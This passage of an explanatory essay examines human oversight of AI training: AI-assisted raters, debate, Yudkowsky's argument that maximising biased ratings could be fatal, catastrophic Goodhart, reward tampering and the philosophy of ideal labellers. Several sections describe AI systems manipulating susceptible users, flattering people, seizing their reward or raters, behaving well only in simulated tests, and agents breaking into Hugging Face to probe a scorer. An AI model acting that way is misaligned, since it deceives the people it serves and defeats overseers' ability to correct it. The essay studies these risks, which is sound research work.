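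But the reply fails if the assistant persuades people without informing them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that raters given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which would remove the benefit of involving a person. The raters who saw an AI verdict with its reasoning did defer more. Recchia and colleagues cite an earlier finding that when a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer, stronger advisers made judges less accurate. Their own participants grew more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

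Developers can reduce this risk by showing evidence without verdicts or by limiting the length of arguments. They can also use a different model from the policy as the assistant, which is less likely to share the policy's mistakes. Using several copies of one assistant helps little. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), errors in repeated votes by one family of small models correlated at 0.94 or more, so any number of votes provided barely more information than one.

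It can also be reasonable to use assisted people where a model alone is more accurate. The models in these experiments mostly answered honestly when asked, so deferring to them worked. Overseers need their own judgement when they can't assume a model is honest, and a comparison with an honest model doesn't measure how well they would do then. Experiments with planted flaws and assigned false positions come closer to measuring this. People in those experiments improved with help but still made many mistakes.

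Leike describes a recursive scheme for work that is too difficult for even an assisted person to judge. People first train assistants on tasks they can judge alone. They use those assistants to judge harder tasks and train better assistants, and then repeat the process. In principle, the machines do the intellectual work of evaluation and people only express their preferences about the results. Leike considers it an open problem when to trust an assistant whose work people couldn't judge unaided. A system might recognise that its overseers can't judge a task and take advantage of that.

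It is also uncertain how far such a scheme could go. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games by Engels and others. For a given difference in ability between overseer and system, debate worked best, but in all four games oversight succeeded less often as the system grew stronger.

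## What hard optimisation of human ratings would produce

People miss many mistakes even with an AI assistant, but the mistakes in those experiments did limited damage. The system gave a misleading answer or wrote a faulty program, and someone with more time could find the fault. Some researchers argue that a far more capable system, optimising the same kind of ratings much harder, would kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the best-known version in 2022, in a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. The argument is item 20 in *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's later edition of the list.

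### Item 20, step by step

The argument runs as follows:

1. People who rate an AI system's behaviour make systematic errors, which Yudkowsky calls "regular, compactly describable, predictable".
2. The most accurate account of how people rate things includes those errors, so a system that learns their ratings perfectly learns the errors too.
3. A system that maximises ratings will choose whatever people rate highest, including things they rate highly by mistake.
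4. For a powerful enough system, the highest ratings come from outcomes in which people die.

There is plenty of evidence that raters share errors, such as favouring confident prose. A commenter on *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue about item 20, suggests one with higher stakes. The commenter expects most people to say there is no limit when asked how much we should be willing to spend to save one child from leukaemia. A system that learned to allocate a health budget from such answers could spend all of it on one patient.

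The claim about fatal outcomes matters most, and item 20 asserts it without argument. Items 18 and 19 support it. An agent can earn a high reward by doing what its operators want, but it can also deceive or replace them and produce the reward itself. Nobody knows a rule about webcam footage that only safe worlds would satisfy. On a small scale, a photograph over the vault's camera could produce the right footage even when the vault isn't safe. A system that had taken over its own reward would have a reason to get rid of anyone who might take it back. Yudkowsky thinks that a sufficiently powerful system could do so by killing everyone at once.

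Item 20 is also conditional, since it concerns a system that maximises ratings perfectly. Yudkowsky thinks training on ratings would probably fail to produce such a system, and that the result would still be fatal if it succeeded. In item 16 he argues that training a system very hard on an exact measure doesn't make it pursue that measure in new situations. His example is that evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans use contraception.

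### How wrong ratings can be before it matters

In the dialogue, Eli Tyre doesn't see why biased ratings should be fatal, and John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, tries to explain. Tyre asks why a slightly wrong reward wouldn't lose only a little value. Wentworth replies that it would lose only a little if the error were small everywhere.

This is easy to prove. Suppose a rating never differs from an outcome's true value by more than ε. Let a be the outcome with the highest rating and b the outcome that is truly best. Then

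value(a) ≥ rating(a) − ε ≥ rating(b) − ε ≥ value(b) − 2ε

so a system that chooses by rating loses at most 2ε. If raters are never wrong by more than half a point out of ten, even perfect maximisation of their ratings costs at most one point. But if they give 10 to a single outcome that deserves 0, a system that can reach that outcome may prefer it to one that deserves 9.

As an exception, Wentworth mentions that large errors can be harmless when an outcome is very bad and people also rate it very low. A system that can avoid the outcome will do so whether people score it at −30 or −50. This no longer holds when every plan carries some risk of the outcome, because a system that underestimates how bad it is may choose a plan that is too risky.

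The argument depends on how far off the worst ratings are. Wentworth thinks the word "bias" suggests data that is nearly right, whereas people's ratings are sometimes far from what they want. After a day at a theme park, he says, the queues take up about 30% of his memory of the day, though they took up 95% of the time. People also tend to underestimate how unhappy a long commute will make them. He expects mild optimisation of such ratings to produce lives that look good but aren't very enjoyable. These examples, which come partly from his memory of a psychology textbook, are evidence of moderate errors. His case for fatal errors relies on what a powerful system could do to the rating process itself.

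### Why training might favour the ratings over what they stand for

Tyre suggests that enough examples might make up for imperfect ratings. Suppose a developer gives a system a trillion examples of happy people, such as people having picnics or reading on a rainy day. The system's concept of happiness won't match anyone's exactly, but it might differ only in ways that don't matter. Tyre wouldn't mind if the system filled the world with happy people who ran on computers. A world of people who acted happy and felt nothing would be horrifying, but a trillion examples might be enough to rule it out.

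Wentworth agrees that the system would probably form a roughly human concept of happiness, and thinks it could do so without any labels. He adds that Yudkowsky would doubt even this. But Wentworth doubts that training on ratings would make the system pursue happiness. Suppose people give the highest rating to the behaviour they want in 990 of 1,000 training episodes, and to something misleading in the other 10. A policy that does what people want gets the top rating 990 times, while one that aims for high ratings gets it all 1,000 times. Training therefore favours the policy that aims for ratings, even if the system understands what people want.

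A powerful system might then act differently depending on what it had learned to treat as a rating. If it had learned to satisfy a person looking at a few snapshots of the world, it might arrange those scenes perfectly and neglect everything else. If it had learned to satisfy the actual raters, it might lock them into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button. Wentworth's mildest example is a system that takes over the rating software and fills its database with thumbs-up ratings.

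Tyre objects that developers could test for this by putting the system in a simulation, letting it try to seize the simulated raters, and marking it down severely if it did. Wentworth replies that a system with a good model of its own training would know that the simulated people weren't producing its ratings. It would leave them alone because seizing them would earn a low score from the real raters. After training, it might be able to seize the real raters, and the same reasoning would then lead it to do so. This could happen even if the system hadn't planned ahead or set out to deceive anyone.

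Tyre's next objection is harder to dismiss. Early in training, a system doesn't have a detailed model of who rates it or how, so it might first learn simpler lessons, such as not hurting people, and some of these might last. This would make the system safe only if it generalised from "don't stab people" and "don't shoot people" to something like respect for people's bodies, because otherwise it may not avoid new ways of hurting them. But it mustn't generalise so far that it reduces all these lessons to "do whatever gets a high rating".

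Wentworth thinks a very general system would rely less on such early habits than people do, though he says this depends on how and when it becomes powerful. Tyre accepts the argument only tentatively, partly because GPT-4 seemed fairly general but more like a collection of overlapping rules of thumb than a planner with a goal.

### Networks that learn well from bad labels

Experiments have found that neural networks often perform acceptably even when many of their training labels are wrong, which we might not expect if training faithfully copied the errors in its labels. In Zack Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist cites this finding and asks why biased ratings should lead to death rather than a slight drop in performance.

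Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, adding up to 100 randomly labelled digits for every correctly labelled one. With 100 added, only 11 labels in 101 were right, compared with 10.1 from guessing, but the best network still recognised 91% of digits in a correctly labelled test set. A network that sorted small photographs into ten classes reached 85% accuracy after training with ten random labels for every correct one.

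If 100 random labels are spread evenly over ten digits, each digit gets 10, and the one correct label brings the right digit up to 11. With enough images, a network can learn from that small difference. The main drawback of noise is that training needs more data. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty.

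In another experiment, Rolnick and colleagues made the labelling errors systematic, so that one wrong digit appeared more often than the other wrong digits. Accuracy stayed high as long as the right label was still the most common, even by a small margin. It fell when the most common wrong label became about as common as the right one.

This supports the optimist about errors that only a minority of raters make. Item 20 concerns errors that most raters make, and the experiment suggests that a network will learn those. For example, when the robot hand hovered between the ball and the camera, people usually labelled it "holding the ball". Rolnick and colleagues also assumed that the errors were random rather than adversarial, and that they didn't depend on the individual image. Neither assumption is safe in reinforcement learning, because the policy produces the outputs people rate and training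 pushes it towards the ones they overrate.

Davis's optimist admits that the experiments may not apply to advanced AI. In a comment below the dialogue, Davis raises a distinction Paul Christiano drew in 2015, which resembles the one between ARC's human simulator and direct translator. Suppose a video consists of a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it an apple. A system that predicts people's labels might answer "apple", but one that works out what is in the video would not.

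Davis accepts that mistakenly building a powerful system that predicts people could be fatal, but thinks the likelihood of this depends on the details of how developers train the system, and that an argument about perfect learning and perfect maximisation can't settle it. That seems right. The label-noise experiments don't refute item 20, but that item assumes perfect maximisation without showing how close real training comes to it.

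### When errors take over the top ratings

Even a system that does optimise ratings very hard won't necessarily do badly. Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas studied this in *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (2023). They write the rating U of an outcome as

U = V + X

where V is its true value and X is the raters' error, and they assume that V and X are independent. They then consider only outcomes with a rating of at least t, and ask what happens to the average true value of those outcomes as t increases.

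The answer depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. They become rare very quickly in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one.

Suppose the true value follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and people rate an outcome at 10. If the error follows the same distribution, the most likely explanation is a true value of 5 and an error of 5, because two large values are far more probable than one enormous one. If the error is instead heavy-tailed, with a probability of 1/x² of exceeding any x above 1, a true value of 0 and an error of about 10 are about 34,000 times as likely as 5 and 5. We can then infer almost nothing from the high rating except that the raters made a huge mistake.

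*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical appendix to this work, states the exact conditions under which the average true value of the selected outcomes falls back towards the average of all outcomes. The error has to be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed, and the ratio of its tail to the tail of the true value has to grow faster than linearly. In a comment on the dialogue between Tyre and Wentworth, Kwa points out that hard optimisation can also go well, because the average true value rises without limit if the true value has the heavier tail or if both tails are light.

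"Catastrophic" here means only that the selected outcomes end up no better than average. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains that, under its assumptions, optimisation can't make them arbitrarily bad. Yudkowsky's fatal outcome therefore requires the error to depend on the true value. This is plausible when a system tricks its raters, because the trick both raises the rating and makes the outcome worse. Another commenter on the dialogue objects to the independence assumption for a similar reason. If you call the difference between any two unrelated functions "error", the error will be large wherever the first function is highest. Kwa agrees that the independence assumption is probably the work's greatest weakness.

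When errors are not independent of true value, improving the raters can also make hard optimisation less useful. Suppose the true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the raters' error is independent and normal with a standard deviation of 2. An outcome's true value is then on average a fifth of its rating, so harder selection always helps. Now suppose the raters improve, so that they judge very good and very bad outcomes perfectly and make their old errors only on mediocre outcomes, those with a true value between −1 and 1. To earn a rating of 10, an outcome must either have a true value of 10, which is practically impossible, or be mediocre and benefit from an error of at least 9, which happens a few times in a million. Nearly all the top-rated outcomes are therefore mediocre, and their average true value levels off at 1 however hard the system optimises.

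Kwa and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the usual penalty on a policy's KL divergence from the starting model isn't a reliable safeguard when the error is heavy-tailed. Suppose that one answer in a trillion gets a rating a million points too high but is otherwise of ordinary quality. A policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand raises its average rating by about 1,000 points. Its KL divergence is only

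0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) − 0.001 ≈ 0.02

and its answers are no better on average than before. With even rarer and larger errors, the gain in rating can grow while the divergence shrinks towards zero. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, the penalty does guarantee good results.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, which is reassuring for RLHF as developers practise it, but they warn that future sources of reward may not. People who score episodes from 0 to 10 can't be wrong by more than 10 points, so the theorems about unlimited errors don't strictly apply to them. The risk from direct human reward depends on what share of the episodes that earn full marks are bad, and how bad they are. A system that searches widely enough may find mostly bad episodes that earn full marks, just as faulty payroll programs won when the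 company picked the best of 500.

### Whether a trained system aims at reward at all

The arguments so far mostly assume that the system tries to get reward. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, rejected this assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that a system needn't care about reward any more than about any other part of its training.

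A policy gradient update uses a score to change the probability of outputs that the policy actually produced. If a policy has never altered the rating database, no update has directly made it more likely to do so. It may have learned to write clear summaries because they scored well, without learning to value scores. Turner would therefore expect training to produce habits and aims that led to reward in the past, which may differ from a wish for high ratings.

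A lot depends on what those habits are. If the system has learned to work out what its raters will like and then do it, training will have strengthened that habit because it earns high scores in many kinds of task. The system could then apply it to ways of getting high ratings that never came up in training. One commenter on the dialogue between Tyre and Wentworth finds Turner's arguments convincing for systems trained like ChatGPT, but not for systems that actively search for new ways to reach their goals. Turner's objection is a good reason not to assume that training on ratings always produces a system that seeks ratings, but it doesn't show that such training never does.

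### Suppose the raters knew everything

Most of this trouble comes from cases where a rating differs from what people want, and perfect labellers would remove those cases. Tyre asks whether the problem would disappear if raters were omniscient, and Wentworth says that, roughly speaking, it would. No policy could earn a high rating by misleading such raters, so training would no longer favour a policy that aims for ratings over one that does what people want.

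It wouldn't favour the policy that does what people want, either. Wentworth points out that "happy people" and "ratings that say people are happy" would match perfectly throughout training, so the ratings couldn't determine which of them the system ends up pursuing. That would depend on other things, such as which goal is simpler to represent. Systems with these two goals could still behave very differently after training, which Tyre says doesn't sound like a minor problem.

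The video game CoinRun is a simple example. The character starts at the left of each level, and the policy earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained policies on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the policies often ran past it to the right-hand end. Every reward in training had been correct, but going right had earned the same rewards as getting the coin.

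The optimist in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* notes that this is easy to fix by putting the coin in a random place in just a couple of per cent of training episodes, which teaches the policy to go to the coin. The pessimist replies that the fix is easy to see afterwards, but that developers of a dangerously powerful system would have to predict the specific failure in advance.

Omniscient raters also make it hard to separate happiness from ratings of happiness in training. Developers could separate the coin from the right-hand end simply by building levels in which they were in different places, but raters who are never wrong provide no episode in which happiness and its ratings differ. Developers could let the system tamper with a mock rating screen and have the raters mark it down. But that low rating would itself be real, so the system could learn either not to tamper or to get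 high marks from whoever really gives them.

Tyre suggests that raters might not need to be omniscient, and that it might be enough for them to know everything the system knows, as they would if researchers solved the problem that ARC posed with its vault. Wentworth thinks this might make the ratings safe enough, but sees two remaining problems. The system might never think about some bad effect of its plans, so raters couldn't find that effect by examining its thinking. Training might also select fixed habits that exploit the raters without the system ever reasoning about doing so. Wentworth also thinks that developers with that much insight into the system would do better to set its goal directly than to train it on ratings.

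### Taking control of the ratings

A system that pursues ratings would have a reason to interfere with the people who give them or the computer that stores them. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* that this holds even if the ratings are always right. They imagine a magic box that displays how good the state of the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward.

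The agent's experience fits two explanations. The reward might depend on the number the box displays, or on the number the camera sees. The agent can find out which by putting a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose the box normally shows 0.6, the agent has 1,000 steps left, and it gives the camera explanation a probability of only 10%. If that explanation is right, the card raises its reward by 0.4 at every step, or 400 in total. If it is wrong, the agent loses at most 0.6 from the wasted step. The expected gain is about 40 and the expected loss about 0.5, so an agent that maximises expected reward will try the card.

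Once the card has worked, the agent has an incentive to keep it in place. It can make removal less likely by gaining more control over its surroundings. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would come into conflict with people over this and would probably win.

The box is a perfect labeller, so the argument also applies to the proposal for perfect human labellers. Even if people judge every episode correctly, their scores still pass through a screen, a network and a database before they reach the learning algorithm. A workforce of thousands has many screens, and many people who could be bribed or threatened.

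But the argument relies on strong assumptions about the agent, which its authors state openly. The agent has to think of explanations at least as well as a person would and plan rationally, running experiments when the information is worth what it gives up. It must not have a strong built-in preference for the explanation its developers intended. It has to be able to test the explanations without giving up much, and to interfere in some way that people can't prevent. Most importantly, it has to be trying to maximise future reward, and Turner doubts that training will produce such an agent. An agent with only a few steps left would also have less to gain. In the example, with one step left, the card would gain the agent an expected 0.04 and could lose it 0.54.

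### What training on approval has done so far

No published case comes close to the fatal outcome in item 20, but several show the same mechanism with milder results. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive the users who rewarded that behaviour. In one conversation, a model told a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week.

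When only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else. An average over all users would have hidden most of the harm, since the ratings were sound for 98% of them. This is what Wentworth means by a measure that is accurate in most places and far off in a few. Adding safety training or filtering the data with an AI judge helped in some settings, but in others it made the manipulation subtler.

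Language models played the users, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn during training to find and exploit a small group of susceptible raters, but not how many real people are susceptible. Careful labellers would presumably be harder to manipulate than users in distress, who have a personal stake in the answer.

Something similar happened to real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened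 the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI had released the update after its standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it measured users' approval and the model had become too good at winning that approval.

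The case is also evidence against the most pessimistic reading of item 20. People noticed the flattery within days, and OpenAI could restore the old version. Yudkowsky's argument is about systems that could prevent this, and the GPT-4o update provides little evidence about them. It also doesn't show that the model was aiming for approval, since a model that had only learned a habit of flattery because it earned good ratings would have behaved the same way.

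In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answer key.

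## Whether human judgement decides which outcomes are good or only reports it

Suppose the labellers see everything that happened, know their subject and have all the time they need, and their scores reach the learning algorithm unaltered. Someone could still disagree with the scores. Whether the labellers could be wrong depends on whether goodness is something they detect or something human attitudes determine.

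### Bridges, jokes and world states

If every engineer in a city expects a bridge to carry a heavy lorry and it collapses under one, the engineers were wrong. Their agreement was only evidence about the bridge's strength. Jokes seem different, because if nobody who understood a joke ever laughed at it, in any mood or company, it would be odd to insist that it was funny.

Human attitudes can determine what is funny in general without any particular laugh determining it. A listener may miss a pun, or laugh only because the boss told the joke. In the same way, human attitudes could determine what is good without any particular labeller's rating determining it.

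Judging a whole world state involves both kinds of question. Whether the payroll program underpays temporary staff is like the question about the bridge, because the reviewer's approval doesn't affect the answer. How much the underpayment matters compared with the money the company saves might be the same kind of question, or attitudes might settle it. Other features, such as how much jazz people play, are matters of taste, and people can differ about them without anyone being mistaken.

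The people who thought the robot hand was holding the ball were wrong about a fact, as were those who approved faulty programs. Such ratings are false on any theory of value. The philosophical dispute is about what labellers still have to judge once they have all the facts right.

### Judgement as evidence of an independent value

One position is that labellers can only report value, just as they can only report the strength of the bridge. *The despair of normative realism bot* describes an ambitious version called non-naturalist realism. This view holds that judgements about value can be true only if there are facts about value beyond everything a scientific picture of the world would include, and that such facts exist.

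The best argument that outcomes have a value independent of human judgement is that people seem able to discover moral mistakes. Many educated people once approved of slavery, and most people now think they were wrong, not just that attitudes have changed. The labeller who was happy to see a lodger pay the rent increases seems mistaken in the same way.

People can check a labeller's judgement of value only against other judgements, including their own on reflection. If value is independent of human judgement, a developer therefore has no way of knowing how accurate even the most careful labellers are. Taking a majority vote doesn't solve this, because Condorcet's theorem supports trusting the majority only if labellers are usually right, which nobody could measure. This doesn't show that there is no independent value.

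### Value as what well-placed judges would approve

Another position is that value depends on idealised attitudes rather than the ones people happen to have. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that moral claims are about how an ideal observer would react. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Peter Railton's 1986 version defines what is good for a particular person as whatever that person, if fully informed and free of errors in reasoning, would want their actual self to want. The answer can therefore vary from person to person, whereas Firth's theory gives the same answer for everybody.

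Firth holds that outcomes are good because ideal observers would approve of them. A believer in independent value might accept that ideal observers always approve of good outcomes, but would say that they approve because the outcomes are already good.

This position is attractive mainly because it allows for mistakes without any mysterious extra facts. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a man who wants his puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is a simple machine without feelings. If he knew, he would stop caring about its happiness. Another person is about to spend $10,000 on a piano, but would give the money to prevent deaths from malaria if she vividly imagined what saving those lives meant. Each is making a mistake by a standard that comes from their own attitudes. The labeller in the tenancy case might be making one too, if she knows the facts about the lodger but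 has never imagined being in the lodger's position.

One problem is that an agent could be fully informed and perfectly consistent and still want as much suffering as possible. On a theory like Railton's, extended to everything an agent values, this agent makes no mistake by its own standard. Firth's requirement of impartiality might exclude it, but then we need a reason to include impartiality in the definition. In other subjects, we can justify such requirements by showing that they make judges more accurate. As David Enoch pointed out in 2005, the ideal judge of what time it is would be someone whose judgement matches the actual time. But if the judges' approval creates value, we can't choose judges for their accuracy about it.

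This position is the most favourable to perfect labellers, because if they came close enough to Firth's ideal observer, their verdicts would be the ground truth. But a labeller who is careful, expert and informed about the episode still falls well short of that ideal.

### Judgement as the exercise of a right to decide

People can also have the final say without being especially likely to be right. If a town votes to build a library instead of a swimming pool, the council has a reason to build the library even if the pool would have been better. The best argument for giving human judgement the final say is that reasonable people persistently disagree about what makes a future good, and an AI system may affect all of them. They can decide together what it should do without first settling that disagreement.

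This position doesn't give every large group of careful people the right to decide which outcomes are good. Labellers whom a company hires for their skill and consistency have no more right to decide than anyone else, and selecting for skill makes them less representative. A right to decide also doesn't justify every decision. A representative panel of tenants might approve of passing rent increases on to lodgers, and the lodgers could reasonably complain that the decision was unfair and that they had no vote.

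### What developers ask of their labellers

Developers have to choose among these positions in practice, whether or not they notice. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that labellers can have. They can extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about something, or exercise authority. The evidence can be about a fact or about what a community thinks. Each role calls for a different way of running the project:

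| What the labels are for | Whom to hire | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Mostly as noise |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | As a sign that some of them are wrong |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | As part of what the developer wants to measure |
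| Authority | A random, representative group | As a conflict to settle by a fair rule |

Treating human judgement as evidence about facts corresponds to the first philosophical position, and treating it as an authority corresponds to the last. The ideal-observer position has no exact counterpart, because a survey of a community's views measures what its members think now, not what they would think if fully informed and impartial.

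Extending the designers' judgement describes at least one important project well, though it isn't a theory of goodness. OpenAI's researchers wrote of InstructGPT that "we are aligning to our preferences", and when choosing labellers they favoured people who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. In a 2022 project, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne classes as collecting evidence.

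Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose. A company that wants to know what the public finds offensive shouldn't dismiss labellers for disagreeing with its staff. If it gives the public authority but removes those who disagree, it also misleads people about who is responsible for the result. Vague instructions cause a similar problem. A labeller asked whether an answer is "harmful" may not know whether to apply company policy, her neighbours' standards or her own conscience, and different labellers will guess differently. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain the low agreement between labellers in many studies.

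Coyne advises dividing the labelling by type of question. People with medical knowledge should judge whether a dose is correct, a sample of the community should judge whether a phrase is offensive, and the company can choose the chatbot's tone. Who won the 2020 US presidential election is a factual question, but a representative group should decide whether a chatbot may take a stance on it, because refusing to answer raises an issue of democratic legitimacy.

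This seems sensible for ordinary chatbots, where a developer can often separate the questions. It helps less with a single score for a whole episode or future, because someone still has to decide how much each part counts. Coyne acknowledges this but replies that any single score already contains such a weighting, and that developers should ask who ought to set it.

### Could a prediction replace the labellers?

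Jain, Bridgers and colleagues divided fact-checking between people and an AI rater. In an online post about that work, they described human values as a subject on which people are by definition more accurate than any AI system. A commenter objected that this fails on hard questions, because people answer differently in different contexts and may reject their own answers when asked about them.

The researchers conceded that the word "accurate" was misleading. They meant that people are by definition the source of information about human values, and that an action doesn't accord with human values if nobody would endorse it even under the best conditions. The critic agreed that people are the source, but a source can still be unreliable. For example, a patient is the best source of information about her own pain but may still describe it badly.

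They still disagreed about what to do. The researchers proposed improving human judgement with expert panels, deliberation and AI assistance. For example, people could answer questions, an AI system could turn the answers into written principles, and the people could then criticise and revise them. The critic thought trying to make people accurate this way was hopeless, because their conclusions depend on things like which books they have read and how someone frames the arguments. The critic wanted developers to look instead for an account of human values that holds up despite this inconsistency. The critic added that a committee reviewing an AI system's plans is a physical system, so a capable enough AI could predict its verdict without it meeting, and that a committee that did meet would be easier to manipulate.

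The researchers asked how anyone would know the predictions were accurate without consulting people. They also pointed out that values change, and that a system that could predict perfectly might deceive its overseers.

If the committee's verdicts matter as evidence, or as approximations of what ideal judges would approve, then an accurate prediction of a verdict is just as useful as the verdict itself. But if the committee has a right to decide, a prediction can't replace its verdict, just as an accurate opinion poll can't replace an election. Someone who believes the committee has that right would have a reason to use only human labellers, however accurate reward models become.

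### Making the ideal labeller exact

In a 2014 proposal, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote ARC's paper on the vault, tried to state precisely what an AI system should do to follow a person's considered judgement. An approval-directed agent, as he describes it, estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer doesn't have to consider every action, or even be present, so most of the ratings the agent estimates are never actually given.

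The overseer's rating scale matters because the agent is uncertain what ratings its actions will get. Suppose the agent can drive over a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing or take a slightly longer route, and it believes the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for the detour and 0 for a collapse, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99 but the detour has 0.995, so the agent takes the detour.

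Approving actions is easier than approving outcomes, because the overseer doesn't have to evaluate the entire future. Christiano also expected mistakes to do less harm. An agent that pursues a badly specified goal has a reason to hide the problem, whereas one with an apathetic overseer would just act half-heartedly. The overseer can also approve changes to the agent, including the choice of a wiser overseer. But the agent can do only what looks good to both itself and its overseer. It would also take any action the overseer would overrate, which is why Christiano wanted the overseer to be at least slightly smarter than the agent.

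The utility version of the proposal for human labellers needs something more ambitious. The encyclopedia-style entry *Indirect normativity* defines its subject as specifying an AI system's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) gave what he believed was the first precise goal of this kind that would not obviously lead to terrible results, but he said it did not adequately solve the problem of controlling AI.

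*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises the method. Developers make a mathematical model of one person's brain and specify an environment in which the modelled brain spends centuries thinking about what is good. The utility function U is whatever the modelled brain produces at the end. U is well defined even if nobody runs the calculation, just as there is a definite number of primes below some enormous number even though nobody could count them. The hope is that an AI system could estimate U well enough to act on it.

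This is a mathematical definition of a perfect labeller, who has unlimited patience and is free of any employer's influence. But centuries of isolated thought might change a person in ways the original person would not accept. Christiano himself worried that someone who thought for very long might stop caring about the real world or decide that it was a simulation, and he considered a few hours of thought at a desk much safer.

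In a later version, he replaced the modelled brain with people living in a future that an AI system protects. These people can pass the decision on to their successors. This keeps the judges close to ordinary people but creates a different bias. If people in one possible future notice that something went wrong in its past, they may not want to report it, because the AI system would then choose a different future and they would never exist.

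Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* defines U(w) as how good he would judge a world w to be after idealised reflection, and compares maximising the expected value of U(w) with maximising that of U′(a), a similar function of actions. He thought that maximising U(w) might be a useful principle for organising a whole system, and that it was unclear whether U′(a) could replace U(w).

### One person, several ideal selves

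All these definitions assume there is a fact about what an idealised person would judge. Carlsmith doubts that there is a single such fact. Real people have a disorganised mix of desires, habits and intuitions, which idealisation is supposed to turn into definite values. They have no definite values beforehand against which to check whether this was done correctly. If their values were already written down somewhere in the brain, idealisation could add knowledge without changing them.

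Suppose a novel turns most of its readers into egoists, without containing any falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on her. Egoism is right for her if her ideal self has read the novel, and altruism is right for her if not. Before reading it, she would call the change brainwashing, but afterwards she would say that the novel had opened her eyes. Full information doesn't obviously settle which description is true, and the order in which she reads things may also matter.

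Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the procedure. The first is to find one that is best for everybody, such as giving people all the facts. But facts alone can't tell people how to resolve a conflict between two things they value for their own sake. The second is to use the procedure the person actually favours. But people can be undecided about the procedure too, and under this option they can't be wrong about which one to use. The third is to use the procedure the person would favour if idealised, which is circular, like asking a group to choose its voting system by using the best one.

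Defenders of idealisation can reply that different procedures might lead to much the same values, though nobody has shown that they do. They can also accept some vagueness, since some people are definitely bald even though the word "bald" has no exact boundary. Perhaps none of a person's plausible ideal selves would want to torture cats, even if they disagreed about much else. That agreement would be enough to make some ratings definitely wrong, and to justify training a system to avoid the outcomes that all those selves reject.

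Carlsmith responds by no longer treating any ideal self as the final authority. A person can consult several imagined advisers, but she then has to choose which to follow, and that choice partly creates her values instead of discovering them. This fits ordinary experience fairly well. But it is a problem for developers who want a definite standard for checking labels, because some of the answers won't exist until people choose.

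One reader of Carlsmith's argument argued that only people who are very unsure what they value can defer to an idealisation without risk. They gain if the procedures converge and lose nothing if they don't, but someone with firm convictions could lose something worth keeping to the result of an arbitrary procedure.

### What a rating refers to

Even a single labeller with settled values may be unable to meaningfully rate the full state of a world. John Wentworth illustrates this in *The Pointers Problem* with an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks which are better. If a genocide is happening but doesn't appear in the pictures, the person won't mark that world down. If pictures of mass graves occasionally appear, the person rates those worlds low, and the system may learn that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news.

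The problem so far is the same as with the vault's camera. People's scores can differ from the true return, which is the total they would give if they saw everything. Wentworth questions whether the true return is always defined.

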